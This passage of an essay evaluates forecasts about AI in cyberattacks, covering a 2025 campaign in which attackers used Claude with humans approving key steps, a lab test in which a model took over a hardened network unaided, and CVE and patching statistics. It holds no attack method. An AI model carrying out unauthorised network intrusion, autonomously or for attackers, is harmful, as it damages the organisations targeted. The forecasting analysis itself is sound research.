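The first judgement is probably true, but scoring it would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI. The second was right as far as anyone knows, because the first known campaign of that kind became public in November 2025. Its probability of 30 percent gives a Brier score of 0.09, which is good.

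The Centre's timing held up better than its reasoning. In 2024 it thought it highly likely that advanced uses would be limited to attackers with good training data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and plenty of resources. Buchanan and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2020. General language models weakened both arguments, since the attackers in the 2025 campaign simply used Anthropic's Claude.

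The Centre's judgement on fully automated attacks is still open. In the campaign Anthropic reported, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, which fits the Centre's view that skilled attackers would stay involved. In a laboratory test, however, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network without help before the deadline, though nobody was defending it. The Centre may still be right about attacks, but the capability arrived sooner than its wording suggested. The agency may have been too reassuring here, even though its job of making organisations take security seriously gives it some reason to exaggerate threats.

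The last judgement can hardly be proved wrong, because it depends on defences lagging and includes no measure of vulnerability. Even with a measure, a 45 percent forecast would score 0.30 if the event happened and 0.20 if it didn't, so neither result would make the Centre look much better or worse.

### The forecasts now open

The boldest open claim is that defenders will win in the long run, but none of the forecasters below gave a date. Garfinkel and Dafoe, academics with no product to sell, made a conditional version in 2019, and Schneier made one in 2021. DeSouza repeated the idea in April 2026 while running a Google business that sells security products, so his optimism is weaker evidence than theirs.

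Five years would be a fair first test of the forecast that defenders will win in the long run. Google counted an average of 10.6 exploited flaws a month in 2025. If its monthly average for 2031 is still higher, defenders will not have won by then. A slightly higher average would prove little, because better detection and growth in the amount of software could both raise it. Anyone who thinks five years is too short should name a longer period.

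A second claim is that a dangerous transition comes first. Schneier warned of one in 2021 but didn't date it. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, places it in 2026 and 2027. The essay is by tchauvin, who had co-written an analysis of Mythos with Epoch AI. According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI vulnerability discovery to favor defense after bumpy 2026-2027 transition*, the essay attributes the danger to slow patching.

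This forecast fails if attackers exploit no more flaws a month in 2026 and 2027 than in 2025, which would mean there was no dangerous transition by this measure. Google's figures up to August 2026 already make this unlikely. The forecast also fails if attackers exploit more flaws a month in 2028 than in 2027, which would mean the transition did not end on time. The second test matters more, because the optimistic half of the forecast depends on it.

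A third claim is that in 2027 flaws will be found faster than they are patched. Few people have said this outright, but it follows from tchauvin's dates and from Anscombe's fear, in August 2026, that organisations would leave more software unpatched. Anscombe's employer, ESET, sells security software and benefits if customers worry about this.

Verizon's figures for 2025 show that organisations fully fixed 26 percent of critical flaws, with a median time to fix of 43 days. The claim fails if organisations fix a larger share in less time in 2027. If only one of the two figures improves, the result is mixed. The number of CVEs shouldn't determine the result, because a single update can fix hundreds of flaws.

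The most precise unresolved forecast already looks badly out of date. In February 2026, FIRST forecast medians of 51,018 CVEs for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028. It described this as continued growth, although both figures are below its median for 2026. Publication would have to fall to about a quarter of November's rate to match the 2027 median. If November's rate continues, about 207,000 CVEs will be published in 2027, more than the upper limit of nearly 193,000 that FIRST set for 2028.
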